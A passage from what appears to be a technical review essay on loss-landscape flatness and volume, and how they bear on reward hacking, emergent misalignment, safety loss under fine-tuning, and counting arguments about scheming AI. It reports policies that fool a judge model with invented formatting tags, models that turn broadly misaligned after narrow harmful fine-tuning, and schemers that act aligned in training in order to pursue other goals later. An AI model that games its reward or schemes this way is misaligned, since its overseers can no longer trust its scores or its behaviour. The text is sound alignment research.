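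2. Small changes to the weights produce small changes to the outputs. If the average reward hardly falls when the weights move, the proxy reward must also be fairly flat around the policy's usual outputs. Two similar outputs will then seldom get very different rewards.
3. If the *true* reward changes only gradually, two similar outputs can't differ much in true value. A proxy reward that gives them very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them.

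The last step leads to an inequality. Suppose the true reward differs by at most *Lδ* between outputs within a distance *δ* of each other. Let *P* be the share of the policy's output pairs that are this close but differ by more than *K* in proxy reward, where *K* is greater than *Lδ*. The proxy's loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$$

With *K* = 3, *Lδ* = 0.5 and *P* = 10%, for example, the excess is at least 0.022 nats per pair.

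The inequality shows that sharp pairs make a proxy reward inaccurate. Flatness rules out this source of error, but the proxy can still be inaccurate for other reasons.

The second step of the argument also assumes that outputs vary continuously with Gaussian noise, that the proxy reward is smooth, and that the weights can move the average output in any direction. These assumptions don't hold for language models. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by meaning, using the network's internal representations. They concede that the true reward may still change abruptly in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. For language models, the support is therefore mainly experimental.

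### Measurements during training

Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion weights, to summarize forum posts. At each checkpoint, they measured sharpness in the weights by making 32 random changes to them and recording the largest resulting fall in reward. They also tracked how accurate the training reward was, using a larger reward model as a proxy for true human preferences.

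Their training method used a KL penalty, which normally keeps the model close to the starting policy, but they periodically reset the penalty's reference to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient became much larger and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell.

This supports a link between flatness and accuracy, but all three quantities followed the same cycle of resets, so they might have fallen together without one causing another. The sharpness measure also partly measures slope. Away from a maximum, some random changes lower the reward just because they point downhill, and taking the worst of 32 changes tends to select them. Random directions mostly detect average curvature, so they could miss a few very sharply curved directions.

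With resets, the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training with a fixed KL penalty. In theory, the best policy after *i* resets is the same as the best policy with a KL penalty *i* times weaker and no resets. But in practice, no fixed penalty did as well as resets, and neither did a gradually weakened one. So the result depended on the path of training as well as on which policy was best under the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter maxima, though they also note that resets keep the policy near a good region found earlier.

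In a separate experiment, they saw the gradient grow as reward hacking began. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on grade-school math problems. They gave a judge model with 1.5 billion weights the correct answer and used it to score each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy learned to trigger wrong scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

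The gradient's size is only an indirect sign of sharpness. Near a maximum with curvature *a*, the slope at distance *x* is *ax*, so the gradient is zero at the maximum however sharp it is, and a large gradient can mean either high curvature or a greater distance from the maximum. When hacking begins, the policy has found a way to raise its reward quickly, and this alone would make the gradient larger. The researchers did not measure sharpness in this run.

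The blog post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes an earlier experiment that looked at curvature more directly. The author trained copies of GPT-2 small to write text with positive sentiment. Some copies also got an extra point each time they wrote the word "Nietzsche", and they learned to repeat it incessantly. The author then moved each network's weights along the direction in which the reward curved most.

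Near the trained weights, hacking and non-hacking networks had similar curvature. Larger changes to the weights showed that the hacking networks were on a "mountain-like" peak, while the others were on small hills. The contrast was greatest when the author changed only the last layer, which most directly controls word choice.

However, the two groups started with very different rewards. The sentiment score is normally at most about 0.5, while a network that writes the bonus word 20 times earns about 20 points. If the same change to the weights removes all of the reward in both cases, the hacking network loses about 40 times as much. A taller peak may therefore reflect only the size of the bonus. Dividing each curve by its maximum reward would give a fairer comparison.

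In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) measured the sharpness of an image generator's reward by changing each generated image slightly in the direction that lowered its reward fastest and recording the drop. During fine-tuning, sharper reward correlated with lower scores from two other reward models used as proxies for human preferences (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). These are trends over training, so other changes during it could also have produced them.

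### Penalizing the gradient

If sharp maxima cause reward hacking, a method that avoids them should reduce it. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with gradient regularization, which maximizes

$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where *J* is the average proxy reward and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. To approximate the penalty's effect on the weights, they compute the gradient, move the weights a tiny distance along it, compute the gradient again and take the difference. They reuse the same responses for both gradients, so the method adds little cost. In one setup, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty raised the time for the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

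The table shows accuracy on unseen grade-school math problems for policies trained with either a rule that checked the answer or a judge model that scored it.

| Training | 0.5 billion weights, rule | 1.5 billion weights, rule | 0.5 billion weights, judge | 1.5 billion weights, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
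| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy ended up far worse at mathematics than before training. The gradient penalty prevented this and did better than the KL penalty. When a rule checked the answers, the gradient penalty still beat no penalty by 3 to 4 percentage points, so it probably improves training in general. But its advantage was 20 and 66 points with the judge, so a general improvement can't explain most of the effect.

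The advantage over the KL penalty is less certain. The results for the larger policy come from single runs. In the math experiments, the researchers reused the strengths of both penalties from earlier experiments without retuning them, and the runs with the gradient penalty used a higher learning rate. They did tune the strengths in a test on following general instructions, where a model with 3 billion weights beat the reference responses 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty, and 44.2% with no penalty.

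On harder math problems with a rule-based reward, the model given ordinary training kept improving on easy questions after 250 steps but got worse on difficult ones. In categories where the starting model scored below 20%, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000, while with the gradient penalty it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues count this neglect of difficult questions as a form of reward hacking. This is a broader use of the term, since the rule checked answers correctly and the policy was not exploiting an error in the reward.

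Methods that favor flat maxima may work partly by keeping a policy's outputs varied. Ordinary training tends to make common correct solutions more common and rare ones rarer. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied sharpness-aware minimization to reinforcement learning on mathematics to preserve the rare correct solutions. Models trained with their method more often found at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, without losing accuracy on a single attempt.

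Their theory counts any output that the verifier rewards as "correct", so it doesn't distinguish a valid solution from an exploit that passes the check. If the exploit is more common than the valid solution, the method should slow the rate at which it replaces the valid solution, but the method could also help preserve a rare exploit.

Developers can also target sharpness in reward directly. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* discourages the policy from choosing a word that earns disproportionately more reward than the alternatives. In an experiment that added a bonus for one word, "Nietzsche", the word appeared in 26% of outputs with this method and 85% without it. Sentiment scores, excluding the bonus, were about the same in both cases. The method suits flaws that depend on one word, but it would probably work less well on exploits whose advantage is spread over a whole response.

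### Flat but wrong maxima

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favor a maximum of the proxy reward that is flat but wrong. The penalty could then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient during training would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this happen and know of no proxy reward with such maxima.

Suppose a reward model gives a slightly higher score for each additional sentence. Similar responses get similar scores, but a policy can still exploit the reward by writing as much as possible. Once its responses reach the length limit, small changes to its weights may make little difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists excessive length as a form of reward hacking, along with repetition and exaggerated style.

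Intended behavior can also be sharp. A correct calculation loses all its reward if one digit changes, while a response that flatters the judge might keep its score under almost any rewording. Here, a preference for flatness in reward would favor the exploit. The exploit may not be flatter in weights, though, because a network with a reliable method of calculating may still get the right digits after small changes to its weights.

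Sharpness can be a warning sign for some exploits, such as strange formatting that confuses a judge, but it doesn't define reward hacking. The proxy reward contains no information about which high-scoring behavior the designers intended.

### When broad misbehavior is the flatter solution

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces much broader bad behavior. For example, a language model fine-tuned only on harmful medical advice may start to express extreme sexism or claim that AI should rule over people. This differs from reward hacking in the usual sense because the model is trained to give harmful answers. But the training data cover only medicine, so the broad misbehavior is an unintended solution that also fits the data.

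In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why fine-tuning finds the broad solution instead of the narrow one. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave harmful answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones.

The narrow solution was difficult to produce. Mixing in good advice on other topics removed the broad misbehavior only when there were 12 good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Soligo and colleagues succeeded by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers on other topics close to the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general questions, so the model can represent a narrow solution.

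The researchers then compared the two solutions in three fine-tuning setups. The simplest adds a single vector to the model's internal activity at one layer. The other two add compact sets of weights called LoRA adapters, one small and one larger, and leave the original weights unchanged.

To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution's added weights up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss with smaller weights. It still had the lower loss when they scaled each solution to the size that minimized its loss.

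To measure stability, they mixed the added weights *x* with random noise *y* at right angles to them:

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x+\varepsilon y$$

The training loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level *ε* in all three setups. By this measure, the narrow solution is sharper in weight space.

Part of this difference may come from the size of the weights. The formula keeps the length of *x* constant if the noise has the same length as *x*, so a solution with larger weights gets more noise in absolute terms. In a quadratic bowl, doubling the noise quadruples the increase in loss. The narrow solution usually needed larger weights, so it could look less stable even if the curvature around both solutions were the same.

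In a third test, the researchers started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The model returned to the broad solution. This shows that the narrow solution is not a stable end point of ordinary training, but not that volume is the reason. The broad solution fits the data better, so training could move toward it even if the two solutions had equal volume.

A model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical data better than one that misbehaves only in medicine. This may be because the narrow model has to recognize medical questions and sometimes fails, though this explanation has not been tested. For example, if the narrow model gives the expected harmful word a probability of 90% on 95% of the examples and 1% on the rest, its average loss is 0.33 nats. A broad model that always gives the word 75% has a lower average loss of 0.29 nats, even though its average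 probability is also lower, because the narrow model's few confident mistakes outweigh its better performance on the other examples.

These measurements are more closely related to volume than the reward-hacking experiments are. Under a Gaussian prior centered on the original model, smaller added weights have a higher density, and greater stability suggests a larger region of good fits. Together, these two properties make it plausible that the broad solution has more volume *near the original model*. But the original model learned a general concept of bad behavior in its earlier training, and random initialization would almost never produce such a concept. The measurements are therefore only weak evidence about volume under the random-initialization prior.

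Stability also depends on the data used to measure it. Soligo and colleagues found that, with added weights of the same size, the broad solution changes predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow solution does. A direction can therefore be efficient for the fine-tuning task but have large effects elsewhere. They acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and they have not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalize.

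### How robust the broad solution is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe emergent misalignment as brittle, which seems to conflict with the finding that the broad solution is stable. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. At first, just 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misbehavior, and it hardly came back when training returned to risky advice.

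The good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, further training on risky advice made the model misbehave again, so the apparent one-way recovery was largely due to the difference in length.

Rao and colleagues use "brittle" to mean that the behavior is sensitive to details of the training data, whereas Soligo and colleagues tested its sensitivity to random noise in the weights. Both findings can be correct, because training on new data moves the weights in a consistent direction, while random noise is spread over all directions. Rao and colleagues reproduced the misbehavior and say their results don't imply that it is absent.

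They also looked inside the model for signs of the change. The gradient was generally larger on risky data than on good data, but neither its size nor sudden turns in the path of the weights reliably coincided with changes in behavior. So although a large gradient accompanied reward hacking in the experiment with a judge, it is not a general warning sign of misbehavior.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training could find a less harmful solution with a different learning rate schedule. A large enough change in the learning rate might move the weights from one minimum to another. The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down.

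They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest difference in alignment score was about 16 or 17 points with only 24 test questions, about 4 with 200 general questions, and about 2 with 320 questions about harmful behavior. The large differences were probably noise from the small test set rather than evidence of a separate, better-aligned minimum.

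On the largest test set, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.84 with training loss, so runs that fit the risky advice better were less aligned. This agrees with the finding that the broad solution fits better. It suggests only that changing the learning-rate schedule is not enough to reach another solution, since the KL penalty in Soligo and colleagues' experiment did produce one. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring sharpness to future work, so we can't tell from their runs whether the minima they reached were flat or whether flatness affected the outcome.

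## Whether the results carry over to large language models

The closest agreement between training and posterior sampling comes from image classifiers that fit every label in a small dataset. Pretraining, which trains a language model from random weights to predict the next token in a huge body of text, meets few of these conditions. Fine-tuning meets more of them, but it starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant volumes are different.

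### Conditions that change with scale

In the image experiments, a posterior sampler chooses among weights that get every training example right. No weights do this for ordinary text, because similar passages continue in different ways and a model can't store all the differences. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, the model holds 128 billion bits, which is less than 0.01 bits per training token.

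With an all-or-nothing likelihood, the posterior would therefore be empty. A graded loss still defines a posterior, but volume then matters less. Huang and colleagues estimated a volume ratio of 10^10,000 between good and bad image classifiers. Over 15 trillion tokens, a loss advantage of about 1.5 billionths of a nat per token is enough to offset that ratio. The ratio can be larger in larger networks, but to offset a loss disadvantage of even 0.001 nats per token, a region would have to be about 6.5 times as wide as its competitor in each of 8 billion directions. Volume is most likely to matter between solutions that fit the text almost equally well, such as networks that differ only on inputs that rarely appear in the text.

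Small networks are usually trained on each example many times, while language model pretraining uses most text once. Each batch is new to the model, so it has little opportunity to fit its training text better than other text of the same kind. This mostly removes the original puzzle of why a network that could memorize its data generalizes instead, but it is still unclear why training picks one behavior over another on inputs unlike the training text. A single pass also approximates a posterior sampler poorly, because the sampler gives the first document as much weight as the last.

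Pretraining does start from random weights, so the initialization distribution is the right prior for it. For fine-tuning, Bayes' rule gives a different one. If *D*1 is the pretraining data and *D*2 the fine-tuning data,

$$P(w\mid D_1,D_2)\propto P(D_2\mid w)\,P(w\mid D_1)$$

In fine-tuning, the posterior after pretraining, *P*(*w*|*D*1), takes the place of the random-weight prior. A behavior that random weights almost never produce can be common under this new prior. Developers have only one pretrained network rather than a sample of networks from this posterior, so in practice the relevant volume is the volume near that network.

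The theory mostly concerns plain SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam or AdamW. Mingard and colleagues found only modest differences between optimizers on handwritten digits, which is weak evidence about a model trained in a single pass over trillions of tokens.

Their method also needs functions that come up repeatedly, as some did on small sets of test images. A language model outputs probabilities, which vary continuously, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can represent uncountably many distinct distributions. Two training runs will practically never produce the same one. Researchers therefore have to set a tolerance and treat all models within it as the same, as Scherlis and Belrose did for Pythia 31M, or group models by a behavior such as refusing a certain request.

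The infinite-width estimate of the posterior leaves out the new internal features that language models form during training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small model that, partway through training, develops induction heads, which are components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fine-tuning may be closer to the infinite-width theory. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare fine-tuning to "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move.

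### Basins around trained language models

Chen and colleagues measured how much random change a language model tolerates. They drew a random direction *δ* from a standard Gaussian, replaced the weights *w* with *w* + *αδ*, and tested the model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. A basin here is the range of *α* over which a score stays nearly constant.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores for mathematics (84%) and general knowledge (76%) did not change up to *α* = 0.0015. The coding score fell from 88% to 80% at *α* = 0.003, to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Across six Qwen2.5 models, the basin grew with model size. The 0.5-billion-weight model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-8B also had basins.

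The researchers then used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Along that direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried.

They conclude that pretraining forms a broad basin of basic capability and that later fine-tuning forms narrower ones, such as those for coding or safety, within or close to it. But they tested only finished chat models, because the purely pretrained versions could not hold a conversation, so they inferred which stage formed which basin from the basins' widths. The safety basin was as wide as the basic capability basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral.

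The floor is flat partly because the scoring counts each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used the model's probabilities for the answers instead, the loss changed smoothly.

A basin that is broad in this sense can still have a tiny volume under random initialization. Suppose the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice for language models. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a ball whose radius is the typical size of the noise at *α* = 0.0015 then has a prior volume of at most about one in 10^(6 billion), wherever it is centered. The basin may extend much further in flat directions that random sampling misses, but its width in random directions is no reason to think that random weights would often land in it.

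It is also unclear whether basins widen during pretraining. Chen and colleagues report that they do, but Springer and colleagues found that the same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer. Springer and colleagues used models with 15 to 90 million weights, pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They scaled the noise to the spread of the initial weights and measured the damage by perplexity. Model size or the choice of measure may explain the conflict, since a right-or-wrong score can stay flat while the loss becomes more sensitive to noise. Springer and colleagues' result agrees with that of Scherlis and Belrose, who found that local volume shrank during training.

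### Why random directions are a poor guide to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than the basin's radius. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues put that radius at about 251, while one pass through a common instruction dataset moved the weights by at most 3.1. Training on harmful examples moved them by only 0.07 in one setup. But when the weights moved in the direction of such training, the model quickly lost its safety behavior while keeping its other abilities.

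High-dimensional geometry can explain this. Suppose safety depends on only 1,000 of the 7 billion directions. A random change of length 251 spreads over all 7 billion, so only about 0.09 of that length falls within those 1,000. A training run that moves the weights by 0.07 entirely within the 1,000 moves them nearly as far in those directions.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the same idea as a null model. If fine-tuning moved in random directions, it would almost never overlap much with a small sensitive subspace, so narrow fine-tuning should be harmless. Real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction. Since a few sensitive directions out of billions barely reduce the volume, a behavior with a large local volume can still be lost in further training.

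### Random search around pretrained weights

Guess and Check becomes practical again when it starts from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of noisy copies that beat the original on a task by a given margin rose with model size. The copies that improved most on one task often got worse at others.

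To exploit this, Gan and Isola drew up to 5,000 noisy copies of the pretrained model, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and had them vote on each answer. The method matched or beat reinforcement learning in most of their tests. The same search from randomly initialized weights scored near zero at every model size. Good solutions are therefore dense near pretrained weights, but not in the initialization distribution.

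Part of the gain came from formatting. On grade-school math, one model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers it already got right into the expected format, and 12.3 points from getting more answers right.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, question whether the gains need nearby experts. They reproduced the gains, then left every weight unchanged and added a fixed random number to the score of each possible token. They selected and combined these variants in the same way. The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In the Countdown task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

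| Method | Countdown | Grade-school math | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| Noise in the weights, 5,000 copies | 91.7% | 89.8% | 80.7% |
| Noise in the token scores, 1,000 variants | 90.7% | 91.9% | 81.3% |
| Vote over ordinary random samples | 92.1% | 89.4% | 77.7% |

Even voting over ordinary samples, with no selection, gave most of the improvement. So varied outputs and voting can explain the gains without a high density of better models. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful structure near the pretrained weights may still exist. Their language experiments also only go up to 7 billion weights, compared with 32 billion for Gan and Isola.

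An older paper, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), supports the view that fine-tuned solutions are easy to find. It showed that fine-tuning works almost as well when it can adjust only a few combinations of parameters. For RoBERTa, which has 335 million weights, adjusting 200 combinations was enough to reach 90% of full performance on one task. A random 200-dimensional slice of such a large space will usually miss a small set of solutions. If slices like this regularly contain solutions, the solutions near the pretrained weights must leave nearly all other directions free to vary.

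### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies fine-tune a model with random changes but no computed gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, created 30 noisy copies of a model at each step, scored them, and updated the weights by

$$\Delta w=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where *α* is now the step size, *N* the number of copies, *ε*i the noise in copy *i* before scaling by its standard deviation *σ*, and *Z*i the copy's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. This raised Qwen2.5-3B from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 copies or more.

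In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that for long stretches of training, every copy scored worse than the current model, yet the model kept improving. Success with 30 copies therefore doesn't show that good models are common nearby.

In many dimensions, the noise vectors have almost the same length, so curvature lowers each copy's reward by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to slope. Averaging then cancels most of the noise. With the settings used by Dailey and colleagues (*σ* = 0.001, *α* = 0.0005 and 30 copies), the update is about one-eleventh as long as the noise in a single copy, and curvature lowers its reward by only about 1/120 as much. Yet in a simple model of the reward, the update moves half as far up the slope as a typical copy moves up or down. The method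 can therefore succeed by measuring the slope, even where better models make up a negligible share of the neighborhood.

Starting from random weights is harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining with evolution strategies requires large populations.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Both reached about 75% accuracy on Countdown, but evolution strategies moved the weights by 87.3 and GRPO by 1.0, in nearly perpendicular directions. Accuracy did not collapse anywhere on the straight line between the two solutions.

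Most of the longer movement was random drift. In directions that don't affect the reward, the theory of Hoy and colleagues predicts a distance of *α*√(*nT*/*N*) after *T* steps with *n* weights and *N* copies. With 100 steps, 30 copies and *α* = 0.00075, this is about 87, almost exactly the measured distance.

The comparison is good evidence that the region of equally accurate models near the pretrained weights is large. It is also evidence against the claim that gradient-based fine-tuning samples solutions in proportion to their volume. In 4 billion dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has less than 1/10^(7 billion) the volume of a ball of radius 87. If GRPO sampled the region by volume, it would practically never end so close to the pretrained weights.

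The model's other abilities also depended on where in the region the training method ended. After the model was trained on four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

### Learning coefficients in language models

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) estimated the local learning coefficient *λ*, the rate at which low-loss volume shrinks, for a language model with 3.3 million weights. The estimates were a tiny fraction of the number of weights and barely varied over ten training runs. This suggests that training repeatedly reaches regions of similar complexity, but it isn't evidence that those regions have the most volume.

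In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient while training small transformers and used it to divide training into stages. Their language model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. It next formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads. The researchers could not determine the main change in a fifth stage. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) extends the method to individual attention heads.

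Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and found that it rose during training. To check the estimates, they rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats. Over much of training, a linear fit to the estimated coefficient accounted for at least 98% of the variation in this number, which rose with the coefficient.

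The check supports the estimates' ranking of checkpoints within a model more than their absolute values. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients. A penalty also keeps the sampler close to the trained weights, so the estimates describe only the volume there. Because *λ* leaves out constant factors, it doesn't give the probability that random initialization would land in that region.

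### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how often training gives a language model a certain behavior with how much volume that behavior occupies. To make this comparison for pretraining, researchers would train many copies of one model from different random weights, sort the copies by behavior, and estimate each behavior's total prior volume at matched loss. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that appears once in 1,000 runs. The volumes are harder to obtain, because current methods measure one region at a time and can underestimate its volume by millions of orders of magnitude.

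A comparison for fine-tuning would take less compute. Researchers could fine-tune the same pretrained model thousands of times, changing only the random seed. They could then compare how often each behavior appears in those runs with how often it appears in samples from a posterior whose prior is a Gaussian centered on the pretrained weights. They would have to start the sampler from several solutions and check that it moves between them. The broad and narrow solutions that Soligo and colleagues found when fine-tuning on harmful medical advice would be a suitable test, since both fit the training data fairly well and a few questions on other topics can tell them apart.

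## Arguments about scheming that rest on counting solutions

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. A schemer and a model that does what its developers want can give the same outputs on every training example, so the loss can't distinguish them, and which one training produces depends on what else it favors. Some AI safety researchers expect schemers because there are more ways to be a schemer than to be the other kind of model. Whether this argument works depends on what one counts, and on whether training selects solutions by number, by volume or by neither.

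### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023) sets out the argument in detail in *Scheming AIs*. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each training episode. A model could earn a high reward because it wants gold coins in that episode, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, as long as it collects coins now to achieve that goal later. So there are "more" schemers that perform well, and other things being equal, training should produce one.

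Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, makes a similar count using people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. There is only one Christ and a few Luthers, but a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

Hubinger then restates the count in terms of complexity, treating a model as a combination of knowledge about the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. Models that perform well need about the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in their objectives. An aligned model has to store the full intended objective or a reliable way of finding it, while a schemer can store the simplest possible long-term goal. The schemer's advantage therefore grows as the intended objective gets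 more complicated. Speed counts against the schemer, because it has to work out each time that it should act aligned.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the "strict" argument, which is that a trained model is probably a schemer because more of the models that perform well are schemers than non-schemers. This relies on the assumption that training is equally likely to select any individual model that performs well. The assumption can fail, just as Bob may eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food, even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". In this version, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it.

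Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, training may easily overcome the difference. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. For a posterior sampler, an average loss 0.007 nats lower for non-schemers over 10,000 training examples would also offset it.

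### The same count for overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that training should produce networks that only memorize their training data. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, while one that only memorizes can do anything on other inputs, so more functions memorize than generalize.

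Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. After training on 992 problems, about 10^430,096,561 of these functions still fit the training data. Only about one in 10^(185 million) of those gets more than half of all the problems right, yet trained networks generalize on this task.

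Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any. The answer then depends on how one describes the possibilities. Bertrand's paradox, for example, concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we randomly choose the chord's endpoints, 1/2 if we randomly choose its distance from the center, and 1/4 if we randomly choose its midpoint. Similarly, treating all goals as equally likely gives a different answer from treating all functions as equally likely.

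Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agreed that such counts are essentially no evidence about what training produces. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to compare how much of parameter space leads to scheming with how much doesn't, which is much harder than counting functions.

The overfitting example defeats the strict counting argument. Belrose and Pope go further, estimating a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming. The example alone can't support that estimate. Carlsmith replied that if training avoids one numerous kind of solution, that is little evidence that it will avoid another, unless the same preference explains both. Similarly, knowing that Bob plays golf in a town full of movie theaters doesn't tell us where he eats.

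### From functions to volume

Hubinger replied that the count should cover programs or settings of the weights, under a realistic prior, and that the argument was never about functions. He said that counting this way predicts generalization instead of overfitting.

To see why, suppose a program is a fixed-length string of bits. A table of the answers to the 992 addition problems takes about 14,173 bits. Suppose a general rule for addition takes 1,000. The remaining bits can have any value, so about 10^3,966 times as many programs contain the rule as contain the table, even though the bits left over after the table can encode every possible set of answers to the other problems.

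The toy unit with 27 settings shows the same thing with weights. "Always 0" is only one of the four functions that fit, but it has 80% of the volume.

Using volume also avoids the problem with indifference, because it doesn't require assuming that all goals are equally likely. Developers draw the initial weights from a known distribution, so the prior volume of a behavior is the probability that a randomly initialized network has that behavior. Belrose accepted this point in the discussion that followed, but objected that "more parameter settings lead to scheming" is an empirical claim that could easily be false.

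If schemers and intended models fit the training data equally well, a posterior sampler's odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{scheming})}{P(\text{intended})}=\frac{N_S\,\bar v_S}{N_I\,\bar v_I}$$

where *N* is the number of goals of each kind and *v̄* is the average prior volume of the weights that pursue one such goal. The counting argument is only about *N*. In a network with a million weights, a lead of 2^100 in the number of goals disappears if the region for each scheming goal is 0.007% narrower in every direction.

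Nobody has measured these volumes. Hubinger accepts counting over parameter space in principle but says researchers don't yet understand it well enough to do so. Turner doubts that the original argument could have been about parameters. He says "only one Christ" makes no sense there, since just reordering a network's hidden units produces an enormous number of parameter settings that behave identically.

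### Which goal is simpler

Although small networks favor simple functions, knowing which goal is simpler would not settle the question. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present the strict count as an argument about simplicity, often without defining simplicity. Hubinger uses the word to mean the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm, while the experiments on small networks measured the complexity of a network's outputs. A schemer with a very short goal could still have complicated outputs, because it behaves as intended in most situations and differently in a few. Even a function that is simple by both measures can have a tiny volume.

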